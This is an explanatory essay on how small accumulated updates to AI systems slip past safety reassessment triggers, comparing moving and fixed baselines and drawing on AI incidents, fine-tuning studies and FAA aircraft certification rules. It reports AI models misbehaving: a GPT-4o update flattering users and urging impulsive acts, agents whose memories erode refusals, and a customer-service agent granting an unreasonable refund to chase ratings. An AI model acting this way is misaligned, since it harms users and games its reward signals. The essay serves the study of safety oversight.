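# Counting Accumulated Small Changes in AI Safety Reassessment

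## How small changes escape a reassessment trigger

AI developers test a system for safety before they release it, then keep changing it. They retrain it on new data, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools and adjust its filters. Most of these changes are small, and few developers want to repeat a full safety assessment for each one, so they need a rule for deciding when the old assessment is no longer good enough. Such a rule can fail unnoticed when each change is too small to require a new assessment but the changes together produce a system that nobody has assessed.

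The assessment often takes the form of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The paper divides a safety case into objectives (for instance, a ceiling on the yearly chance of a catastrophe), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. The scope matters most here, because once the system or its setting has moved outside it, the argument no longer applies, even if it was sound when it was made.

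Engineers in older industries treat the safety case as something to maintain. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and they describe it as a through-life document, running from early development to decommissioning. They criticize writing on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. This criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch of a safety case includes expiry conditions.

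A reassessment checks again whether a system is still safe enough, and it need not cover everything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns that a safety claim can lapse "without an obvious failure" after a firmware update, a recalibrated sensor or a new group of users. It recommends analysing each safety-relevant change, retesting narrowly after minor ones and re-evaluating the whole system after major ones.

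A reassessment trigger is the rule that determines when a reassessment must happen. Time-based triggers fire on set dates. Event-based triggers fire after events such as a new attack campaign or an evaluation result that overturns an assumption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that a purely calendar-based schedule brings too few updates when things move fast and wasted work when nothing has changed. The expiry conditions of Buhl and colleagues draw on both types. In their sketch, a developer must prepare a new safety case once the system has used up a year's worth of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), or once additional training exceeds 10 percent of the computation used in the original training. They offer these figures only as illustrations.

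That 10 percent is the threshold at which a trigger fires. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in government agencies, likewise proposes extra procedure when an update moves outcome measures past a threshold the agency has set in advance, because full process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment". *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) instead tells makers of medical AI to treat any modification as a new model iteration, so no change is too small to count. But the same passage ends by recommending reassessment after any "material change", which reintroduces a threshold.

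A limit on change also needs a baseline, which is the version a reviewer compares the new one with. A moving baseline advances to the newest version after every accepted change, so the reviewer always compares consecutive versions. A fixed baseline stays at the last fully assessed version, and the accumulated change is the difference between that version and the current one.

### Twelve updates

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful responses per 100,000 test prompts when its developer completes the safety case. The developer must reassess the chatbot if that rate rises by more than 10 percent. Over the next year the developer ships twelve updates, and each raises the rate by 3 percent of its current value.

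| Version | Harmful responses per 100,000 prompts | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 1,000 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 1,030 | 3% | 3.0% |
| Update 2 | 1,061 | 3% | 6.1% |
| Update 3 | 1,093 | 3% | 9.3% |
| Update 4 | 1,126 | 3% | 12.6% |
| Update 8 | 1,267 | 3% | 26.7% |
| Update 12 | 1,426 | 3% | 42.6% |

With a moving baseline, the reviewer approves twelve successive rises of 3 percent, and the trigger never fires. Because the rises compound (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43), the chatbot ends the year with a harmful-response rate about 43 percent above the one in its safety case. With a fixed baseline, the trigger fires at the fourth update, when the accumulated change reaches 12.6 percent.

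The problem doesn't depend on each update being 3 percent. Under a moving baseline, a limit on each step doesn't limit the total, so twelve updates of 9 percent each would nearly triple the rate without a single reassessment. A percentage limit also allows larger absolute increases as the rate rises. The first update could have added 100 harmful responses without firing the trigger, while the twelfth could have added 138. Under a fixed baseline, smaller steps delay the reassessment but don't prevent it. Steps of size *g* and a limit of *L* fire the trigger at the first update *n* for which (1 + *g*)ⁿ is greater than 1 + *L*. If each update raises the rate by only 1 percent, that happens at the tenth update.

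A fixed baseline does not by itself keep the rate down. If the reassessment at the fourth update ends in approval, the count resets to zero, update 4 becomes the new baseline, and the trigger fires again at updates 8 and 12. If the developer approves the system all three times, the rate still ends up 43 percent above the original. The fixed baseline does create three occasions when somebody has to examine the system afresh and may reject it. But if the reviewers ask only whether the system is acceptably close to the last one they approved, they repeat the original mistake in steps of 12.6 percent.

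Rules with other purposes can have the same fault. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes an alarm for the point at which AI greatly speeds up a company's own AI development. In its basic form, the alarm compares each frontier model with the one before it, and goes off if capability is growing at five or more times a reference rate and the two models are at least three months apart. A company that releases a model every two months can never set it off, however fast the models improve. The paper fixes this by comparing the newest model with one at least three months older. That works for measuring speed, but it would not be enough for a reassessment trigger, because the baseline still moves forward as the system changes.

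### Why "not materially different" does not carry over

The second of two updates can be materially different from the assessed version even if neither update is materially different from the version before it. In logical terms, "not materially different from" is not transitive. Comparing each update only with the previous version can seem sufficient because equality is transitive. If update 1 is equal to the assessed version and update 2 is equal to update 1, then update 2 is equal to the assessed version.

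*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) works out the mathematics of human preferences when small differences go unnoticed. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups. The first has one cube, each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last has five. The person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last, because the 400 small increases add up to four cubes.

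Luce called this structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, every item has a score *u*, and *x* counts as better than *y* only if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + δ, where δ is a fixed threshold. Items whose scores lie within δ of each other tie. If three items score 0, 0.6δ and 1.2δ, the middle one ties with both of the others, but the outer two do not tie with each other. A reassessment limit has the same form, with the limit as δ. For a percentage limit, the score is the logarithm of the harmful-response rate. If each of *n* successive updates ties with the version before it, the scores of the first and last versions can differ by as much as *n* times δ, and this bound grows with every update.

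Lowering the limit does not fix this. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* notes that indifference is not transitive if people have any just-noticeable difference (the smallest difference they can detect) above zero. By the same reasoning, comparing each version only with the previous one would be safe only with a limit of zero, which would require reassessment after every change.

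For an AI system, the threshold can come from the rule or from the measurement, and in the chatbot example both apply. If two successive versions are tested on fresh sets of 100,000 prompts, chance alone will make their counts of harmful responses differ by around 45 (one standard deviation). An update that adds 30 harmful responses is too small to detect against that variation, just as a hundredth of a sugar cube is too small to notice. The 426 extra responses after twelve updates are far more than chance would explain.

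Comparisons between harmful-response rates are transitive because the rates are numbers, but the coarse verdict of "no material difference" is not transitive. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because the reviewer makes one direct comparison with the assessed version instead of relying on a series of verdicts. The problem does not depend on whether a rational person's preferences must be transitive, which is a long-running dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports a strong tradition, especially in economics, of holding that they must be.

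The encyclopedia also describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn that is closer to a developer's situation. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings, numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each increase seems worthwhile, yet he can end up in so much pain that he would gladly give up the fortune to return to zero. Updates are tempting in the same way because each one brings some benefit, such as a faster answer, a new feature or a better benchmark score. Unlike Quinn's man, a developer can usually go back to an earlier version, but only after somebody notices a reason to do so.

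The inference from neighbour to neighbour is therefore invalid. We would need experiments to tell whether real updates drift in one direction or cancel out.

### Four routes to the same failure

In the chatbot example, every update pushes the same measure in the same direction, which is the simplest way for small changes to escape a trigger. This can happen without any update being bad in the ordinary sense. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, cites work in which "seemingly benign adaptation" weakened a model's earlier safety behaviour, and concludes that developers need to assess safety separately from gains in capability. A fixed baseline catches this kind of drift if somebody measures the quantity that is drifting, but neither baseline will help if the chatbot is getting worse at something outside the test set.

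Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Suppose one team gives an assistant a memory that lasts between conversations, and another team lets it send email without asking for confirmation. Each team tests its change on the assessed version and finds no harm. The combined system can remember what one user confided and email it to someone else. Both measured effects are zero, so adding them up doesn't reveal the problem, even if the developer uses a fixed baseline. The developer would find it by testing the complete current system against that baseline on tasks that use both features.

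*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends this kind of whole-system test because retained memory, tool policies and workflows can alter behaviour even when the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Merging two models raises a similar worry, since their safety properties can interact in the merged model. For detecting interactions, what gets tested matters more than which baseline is used. A reviewer with a moving baseline would also see the jump by testing the whole assistant just before and just after the second feature was added. Twelve changes that can each be on or off make 4,096 combinations, but whole-system testing only has to cover the ones the developer deploys, because users don't encounter the others.

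A developer might also deliberately split one large change into small ones. If reviewers compare each version only with the one before it, the developer can make a 43 percent change in twelve parts without a reassessment. The wording of the expiry condition on additional training also matters. If the 10 percent limit applies to each training run, five runs of 9 percent don't trigger it, but if it applies to all training since the safety case, the second run exceeds it. Aviation's changed-product rule, which governs when a modified aircraft design must meet newer standards, also has to deal with the temptation to split changes. A fixed baseline prevents simple splitting, because the difference between the assessed version and the present one is the same however many steps the developer took. Reviewers also don't have to prove intent, which helps because deliberate splitting and ordinary frequent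 releases look the same from outside. However, a fixed baseline doesn't prevent splitting across systems. If the developer gives the seventh version a new product name and starts a new count, each count can stay under the limit.

The remaining way for small changes to escape the trigger is for the standard to loosen. Suppose the chatbot's developer raises the limit from 10 to 15 percent just before the fourth update and to 20 percent just before the fifth. The fixed baseline is still in place and the reviewer still measures the accumulated change correctly, but reassessment isn't triggered until the seventh update, when the rise reaches 23 percent. A narrower definition of "harmful response" would have the same effect less visibly, by lowering the count. A fixed baseline doesn't catch this because it fixes the system's starting point but not the standard.

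There is some evidence that standards in AI change over time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frontier AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies state what would make a model too dangerous and what they will then do. Of the changes traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64 percent of material changes on a strict reading, which requires the account to make clear whether a commitment became weaker or stronger, and 30 percent on a lenient reading, which requires only a mention. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

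These figures need caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually checked about a third of the 710 entries, and no second person coded them independently. The coding rules also count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the 75 percent figure. And a framework is a company-wide policy, so a weaker one does not prove that any particular trigger failed to fire. But a reviewer who wants to catch this route has to keep a fixed reference point for the standard as well as the system, by applying the original limit and test alongside their replacements. Otherwise each relaxed limit becomes the starting point for the next, a habit sociologists call normalization of deviance.

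## Evidence that small changes add up in AI systems

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, that went wrong even though each of its parts had looked fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in less than a year. For each update, it often tests many minor training adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch.

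OpenAI's update of 25 April combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combined model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI traces this to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

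On this account, the changes in the update caused harm only in combination. But OpenAI calls the account an "early assessment", and its post reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Three days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If the ratings signal caused nearly all the harm, the update was mostly one bad change released alongside several others. The memory feature doesn't show which explanation is right, since OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

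The combined model went through OpenAI's usual checks. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. The small number of users who were given the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It gave the users' response more weight than the testers' impressions, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

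OpenAI tested the whole system and still missed the problem because it didn't measure sycophancy. The post gives no sycophancy scores for the earlier updates, so it is unclear whether the model had been getting more sycophantic for months.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch.

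### Anthropic's two post-mortems

Anthropic has twice traced complaints about its Claude models to several causes at once. Both cases concern answer quality, not safety, but the company published dates and figures, so it is easier to follow how the causes interacted than in OpenAI's case.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025. The first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests over its servers, sent more traffic to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, about twenty times the initial share.

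A repair exposed another bug. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for an error in how the system chose the next piece of text. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault in the compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the chips). The remaining bug, a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, was unrelated to the others.

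Overlapping small changes were therefore only part of the cause. The underlying faults were real, but two of them did damage after a change that looked routine or even helpful. The changes interacted, and there is no sign of gradual drift. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

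Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, in March and April 2026, which mainly concerned the company's programming assistant. It also had three causes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, accepting slightly lower intelligence on most tasks in return for much shorter waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
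- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began only after both had ended. Users saw what looked like one broad decline because each change affected different traffic on a different schedule.

The instruction about short answers is the closest match to a change that seems harmless alone. Anthropic, a well-resourced developer, tested it internally for several weeks and found no regression. The company discovered the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one by one. One of those evaluations showed a 3 percent drop, the same size as each step in the earlier chatbot example.

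Lowering the reasoning effort was different because Anthropic knew about the loss and judged it worthwhile. Enough decisions like that would add up to drift, but this was only one, and the company reversed it after users complained. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the assistant's system prompt.

### Successive rounds of fine-tuning

Experiments provide better evidence on accumulation than post-mortems do, because researchers can rerun an experiment without one of the changes. Many of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the data are harmless. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they found that as few as 10 adversarial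 examples can compromise safety, and that ordinary instruction data sets such as Alpaca and Dolly also degrade it.

Later work supports this. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models became more willing to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, labelled film reviews or code. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues, who chose harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations and made the model less safe by training it on them. A reviewer who only reads the training data could easily find nothing wrong with it.

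Those experiments mostly measured a single round. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, and after each one measured a safety score that averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which steers training away from the parts of the model most important for safety and runs a short repair if refusals fall too far. The percentages below are calculated from their scores.

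| Latest subject | Ordinary fine-tuning: score | Fall from previous version | SafeAnchor: score | Fall from previous version | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 91.4 | – | 91.4 | – | – |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 14.3% | 89.8 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Law | 61.5 | 21.5% | 87.1 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Code | 43.6 | 29.1% | 85.2 | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 25.0% | 83.4 | 2.1% | 8.8% |
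| Science | 24.9 | 23.9% | 81.6 | 2.2% | 10.7% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost nearly three quarters of its score, a clear drift in one direction. But this is weak evidence that changes can accumulate without triggering a reassessment, because none of the steps was small. The first step alone would have exceeded a 10 percent limit under either baseline.

The SafeAnchor runs are more relevant here, although Guo and colleagues present them as a success, which they are compared with the alternative. No step lowered the score by more than about 3 percent. A reviewer who compared each version with the previous one and allowed drops of up to 5 percent would have approved all five versions. Comparing each version with the original model would have triggered a reassessment after the third. SafeAnchor's repair rule uses a fixed baseline of this kind. It is triggered if the refusal rate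 on 200 harmful prompts falls more than 5 percent below the original model's, which happened three times in the fifteen rounds of the main experiment. But the rule measures only refusals, so the broader score can keep falling without triggering it.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions) in all six possible orders, and gave the model 240 harmful prompts after each task. In all twelve sequences, the model complied more often at the end than at the start. On average, compliance rose from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama.

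The order of training mattered a great deal. When Llama learned the science questions first, its compliance rose from 5.8 to 10.4 percent. When it learned them last, compliance rose from 30.4 to 43.3 percent in one sequence and to 52.1 percent in another. A team that tested the science data only on the assessed model would have measured a rise of about 5 points, but the same data would have caused a rise of about 13 or 22 points in the model it released. This shows both drift and interaction, so nobody can safely estimate the accumulated change by adding up the effects that each change had on the original model. Guo and colleagues found almost no effect of order with ordinary fine-tuning, where all six sequences ended between 40.5 and 44.9. They used different tasks, a different Llama model and a different score, any of which might explain the disagreement.

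Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three slices and trained the models on them one after another. Compliance rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, compared with 7.1 and 24.6 points, respectively, after a single round on 5,000 code examples. One run per model can't settle the question, but splitting the data did not eliminate the damage. None of these incidents and experiments involves a developer splitting a change to avoid a reassessment.

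### Agents that change their own memory and tools

An agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with tools. If it also saves its own memories and tools, small changes can accumulate between releases without anyone approving each one.

In one of the experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), two variants of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model invented coding problems and learned from solving them. Every 10 training steps, for 200 steps, the researchers measured how often the models responded safely to harmful prompts. The rate declined gradually. This is among the best evidence of drift because it includes about twenty measurements, while most studies have two.

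In another experiment, a coding agent built on the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B summarized lessons from its own work over three rounds of software tasks. Its refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 99.4 percent before the tasks to 54.4 percent afterwards, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 percent.

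The experiments on tools and workflows look more like interaction. Shao and colleagues had agents create a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of cases were unsafe. In nearly half of those, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, so a check when the tool was created would have passed it. An automatic search for a better coding workflow ended with an innocuous-looking design that generated three answers and combined them. The refusal rate for risky requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, apparently because the combining step favoured more detailed answers, which could be more harmful when the request was harmful.

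In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn entirely from harmless web and household tasks, without changing the models' weights. All seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On a test of web agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 percent as its memory grew during use. To check whether a longer prompt alone could explain the rise, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38 percent.

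Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that a memory of a completed task is a record of acting, so it encourages the agent to act when it should refuse. Each entry was harmless, yet retrieving more of them at a time made GPT-4o less safe. As the agent drifted, its rate of harmful actions rose sharply at first and then levelled off, though safety declined somewhat further in runs of more than 800 steps. A developer who begins monitoring a few weeks after launch may miss most of the drift.

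### Changes that cancel out, and failures with a single cause

Small changes can partly cancel out. After the first task in each of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, 14 of the 24 remaining steps raised harmful compliance, 8 lowered it and 2 left it the same. In one sequence, training on code lowered Mistral's harmful compliance from 72.9 to 57.9 percent. Some of the smaller falls could be chance, since 240 prompts leave an uncertainty of about 3 points (one standard deviation). No sequence returned to its starting level, so the cancellation was incomplete. Still, a reassessment trigger that counted every update as harmful would have overstated the total change.

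Updates can also make a model safer than it was when its developer assessed it. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each round of training, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 52.1 percent to an average of 1.0 percent. However, its refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. When they instead trained the model to reproduce its original outputs on the same examples, both rates stayed much closer to their original values, at 46.7 and 18.1 percent respectively. Whether the much more cautious model is an improvement depends on who is using it, and a reviewer who looked only at harmful compliance would miss the rise in refusals.

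Two studies of capability, rather than safety, also had opposite results. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents overwrote a limited bank of saved skills as they moved from one kind of mathematics problem to another, and their algebra got worse. In *MemSkill* (2026), a skill bank improved over successive rounds. Its designers saved a copy after each round and went back to the best earlier copy whenever a new one did worse. The systems differ in other ways too, but comparing each version with the best one so far stops small losses from building up unnoticed.

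Some failures have one cause, and adding up small changes would not have predicted them. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each checkpoint used only 10 test questions, so the safety curve is crude, but the refund is a convincing explanation for the collapse.

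Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also studied bad changes that persist in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, in which only the skill library carried over between tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm reappeared in a later session of entirely harmless tasks. However, 9 of the 21 tasks in each episode were deliberately malicious, so the study does not show harmless changes adding up. Screening skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the later session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent.

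These results are a reason to be wary of simple formulas. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a 1 percent loss of safety per generation becomes a 40 percent loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61), but the figure is not a measurement, and the formula does not fit the early rise and plateau in Zhao and colleagues' agents or the sudden collapse of the refund agent. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a theory in which a model stays safe while its weights remain within a certain region and becomes unsafe abruptly at the edge. If the theory is correct, a long run of updates could produce almost no measurable change until one crosses the edge, and comparing the model with a fixed baseline would give little warning.

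None of this work follows a frontier model's safety case through a long run of updates that each stay below a limit. The nearest experiments are Guo and colleagues' five rounds of fine-tuning and Shao and colleagues' 200 steps of self-training. Both used small models, and neither involved a safety case or a developer deciding what to release. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved leading commercial models, but the post-mortems contain no safety scores for successive versions. A proper study would need the original safety case and every released version, including the minor ones, and few people outside a developer could assemble these. It would also need the developer's actual decisions to show whether standards loosened over time, because a laboratory benchmark normally applies the same scoring throughout.

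## How aviation rules count earlier design changes

Aviation regulators faced the problem of accumulated change long before AI developers did. An aircraft model can stay in production for decades while its maker lengthens the fuselage, raises the permitted weight and fits stronger engines. Each version may differ only a little from the one before. Since 2000, the United States has required applicants to count relevant earlier changes together with the one they are proposing, so the rule's weaknesses have had time to appear.

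A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Its certification basis is the set of safety requirements the design must meet. Because the FAA keeps amending its requirements, the basis specifies the dated version of each one that applies. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, and another company that wants to modify the design can apply for a supplemental one. Either way, someone has to decide whether the changed design can still meet the old versions or must meet the current ones.

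Two federal regulations govern that decision. Under 14 CFR 21.19, a sufficiently extensive change requires a new type certificate. Under 14 CFR 21.101, any other change must meet the latest requirements unless the applicant qualifies for an exception. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), also known as AC 21.101-1B, is the guidance on how to apply them. Applicants don't have to use its method, but those who do must follow all of it. It sorts changes into these classes:

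| Class | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The change has no appreciable effect | It automatically counts as not significant |
| Major but not significant | The general configuration and principles of construction stay the same, and the assumptions behind the original certification still hold | The applicant may keep the existing requirements if the FAA finds them adequate |
| Significant | At least one of those conditions fails for the product as a whole | The changed and affected areas must meet the latest requirements, apart from exceptions |
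| Substantial | The change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation of compliance | The applicant needs a new type certificate, and the whole product must meet current requirements |

A chatbot developer's trigger determines whether anyone re-examines the system at all, whereas a major aircraft change is examined whatever its class, and the class determines how modern a standard the aircraft has to meet.

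### Why the FAA adopted the 2000 rule

In the Federal Register (2000), the US government's journal of official notices, the FAA explained how the problem arose. Until the early 1940s, an applicant who changed a product, even just by using an alternative engine, needed a new type certificate and had to meet current standards. This cost little because the standards hardly changed over short periods. When technology and standards began to change quickly, the requirement became expensive, and the FAA's predecessor limited it to quite extensive changes.

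Manufacturers had good reason to keep amending old certificates, because developing a new design had become very expensive. Some aircraft in production in 2000 had evolved from 25-year-old models. The FAA observed that each changed product might "differ little from its immediate predecessor" while the whole series produced something considerably different from the original. It didn't claim that these aircraft were unsafe, and it noted that they had features addressing the intent of most current standards. But nobody had required their makers to show that the aircraft met all of those standards.

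Under the old rule, an applicant could usually keep the requirements already in the type certificate. The FAA could impose later ones only by showing that the old ones were inadequate, and it had no authority to impose them simply to raise the level of safety. The 2000 rule made the latest requirements the default and required applicants to show why they should not have to meet them. The FAA wanted an "essentially new product" that emerged from a series of changes to be about as safe as a comparable new design.

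The proposal drew more than 90 comments. Fairchild Aircraft suspected that the FAA's real concern was unfair competition, since makers of new designs had to meet stricter standards than makers of amended ones. The FAA acknowledged that this concern had helped to prompt the rule but said that safety was the justification. Another commenter made the more serious objection that if changes became more expensive to certify, companies would stop making them, including changes that improved safety. The FAA disagreed but gave no evidence. More than half of the comments focused on small aircraft and on companies that modify aircraft already in service. The final rule eased the procedure for airplanes up to 6,000 pounds and non-turbine rotorcraft up to 3,000 pounds.

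### Adding the earlier changes

An applicant first identifies the baseline product, the exact configuration it intends to change. This can be the newest approved version, but the FAA also requires the applicant to count "previous relevant design changes" made before that version. These are changes whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust or weight or repeated additions to the fuselage.

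In the FAA's worked example, an applicant proposes to raise an aircraft's weight by 5 percent. Earlier projects raised it by 4 percent and 3 percent without upgrading the certification basis, so the applicant must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. Adding the three increases gives 12 percent, and compounding them gives 12.5 percent.

The FAA's tables of typical changes show what difference this makes. For small airplanes, the FAA lists an increase in maximum takeoff weight of less than 5 percent as not significant, unless it invalidates assumptions used to justify the design. For transport airplanes, the category that includes airliners, it lists an increase in design weight of more than 10 percent as significant. If the 3 percent increase came first, the comparison looks like this:

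| Weight increase | Running total | Under 5% when judged alone? | Under 5% when judged by the total? | Total over 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4% | 7% | Yes | No | No |
| 5% | 12% | No | No | Yes |

For a transport airplane, no single step comes near 10 percent, but the total exceeds it. A small airplane passes its 5 percent figure at the second step. That alone doesn't make the change significant, because the small-airplane tables include no weight threshold for significance. The FAA would have to judge whether the assumptions behind the original certification still held for the heavier airplane.

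The applicant next sorts the changes into related and unrelated groups. Changes are related if one depends on another. For instance, a manufacturer may add a section to the fuselage to carry more passengers. This makes the aircraft heavier, so it may need more thrust. The FAA treats these changes as one group. New cockpit displays installed at the same time would normally form a separate group, because the aircraft doesn't need them to carry more people. A new cabin interior belongs with the longer fuselage, since cabin length affects evacuation and what happens to passengers in an emergency landing.

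The applicant proposes a class for each group, and the FAA makes the final decision. The class depends on how the group affects the whole product. For example, switching the airframe's primary structure from metal to composite material changes the principles of construction, and pressurizing a previously unpressurized cabin invalidates the original assumptions. If a group is significant, the applicant must identify which other areas it affects, including unchanged parts. Adding a fuel tank and a new fuel-conditioning unit can bring the entire fuel system into the affected area, including the existing tanks.

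### Resetting the count

In aviation, an approved change stays in the count until the applicant meets newer requirements for the area it affects, whereas in the chatbot example, approval after a reassessment reset the count to zero. Suppose the manufacturer in the weight example had shown, when it made the first increase of 3 percent, that the affected structure and performance met the latest requirements. That increase would then drop out of the count, and the next two would total about 9 percent, which is below the transport-airplane figure.

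The count resets separately for each area. The *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written largely by industry experts to advise the FAA, gives the example of a manufacturer that adds a row of seats and raises the maximum takeoff weight by 9 percent. The manufacturer later updates the cockpit displays, then proposes a further weight increase of 10 percent. The version with the new displays can serve as the baseline product, but the manufacturer has to count a 19 percent increase in weight, because neither earlier project upgraded the requirements for loads and structure.

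An exception doesn't reset the count either. The FAA gives the example of three models on one type certificate, in which the X-200 derives from the X-100 and the X-300 from the X-200. A manufacturer proposes to change the X-300, but its requirement for how well the structure tolerates damage still dates from the X-100, because the FAA granted an exception for the X-200. The applicant must examine the combined effect of the two earlier redesigns and determine whether that requirement must be updated to a later version. Keeping separate counts takes more work, but it prevents an upgrade in one area from hiding an old requirement in another.

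The FAA also has a rule against splitting up a design change so that its parts are classified separately. An applicant who plans to reach a new design in stages should declare the whole sequence in the first application, and the FAA bases its classification on all the changes needed to complete the plan. If the FAA decides that an application belongs to a sequence of related changes, it reconsiders them as a group. Counting previous changes also covers cases where the applicant never had a plan or didn't disclose one.

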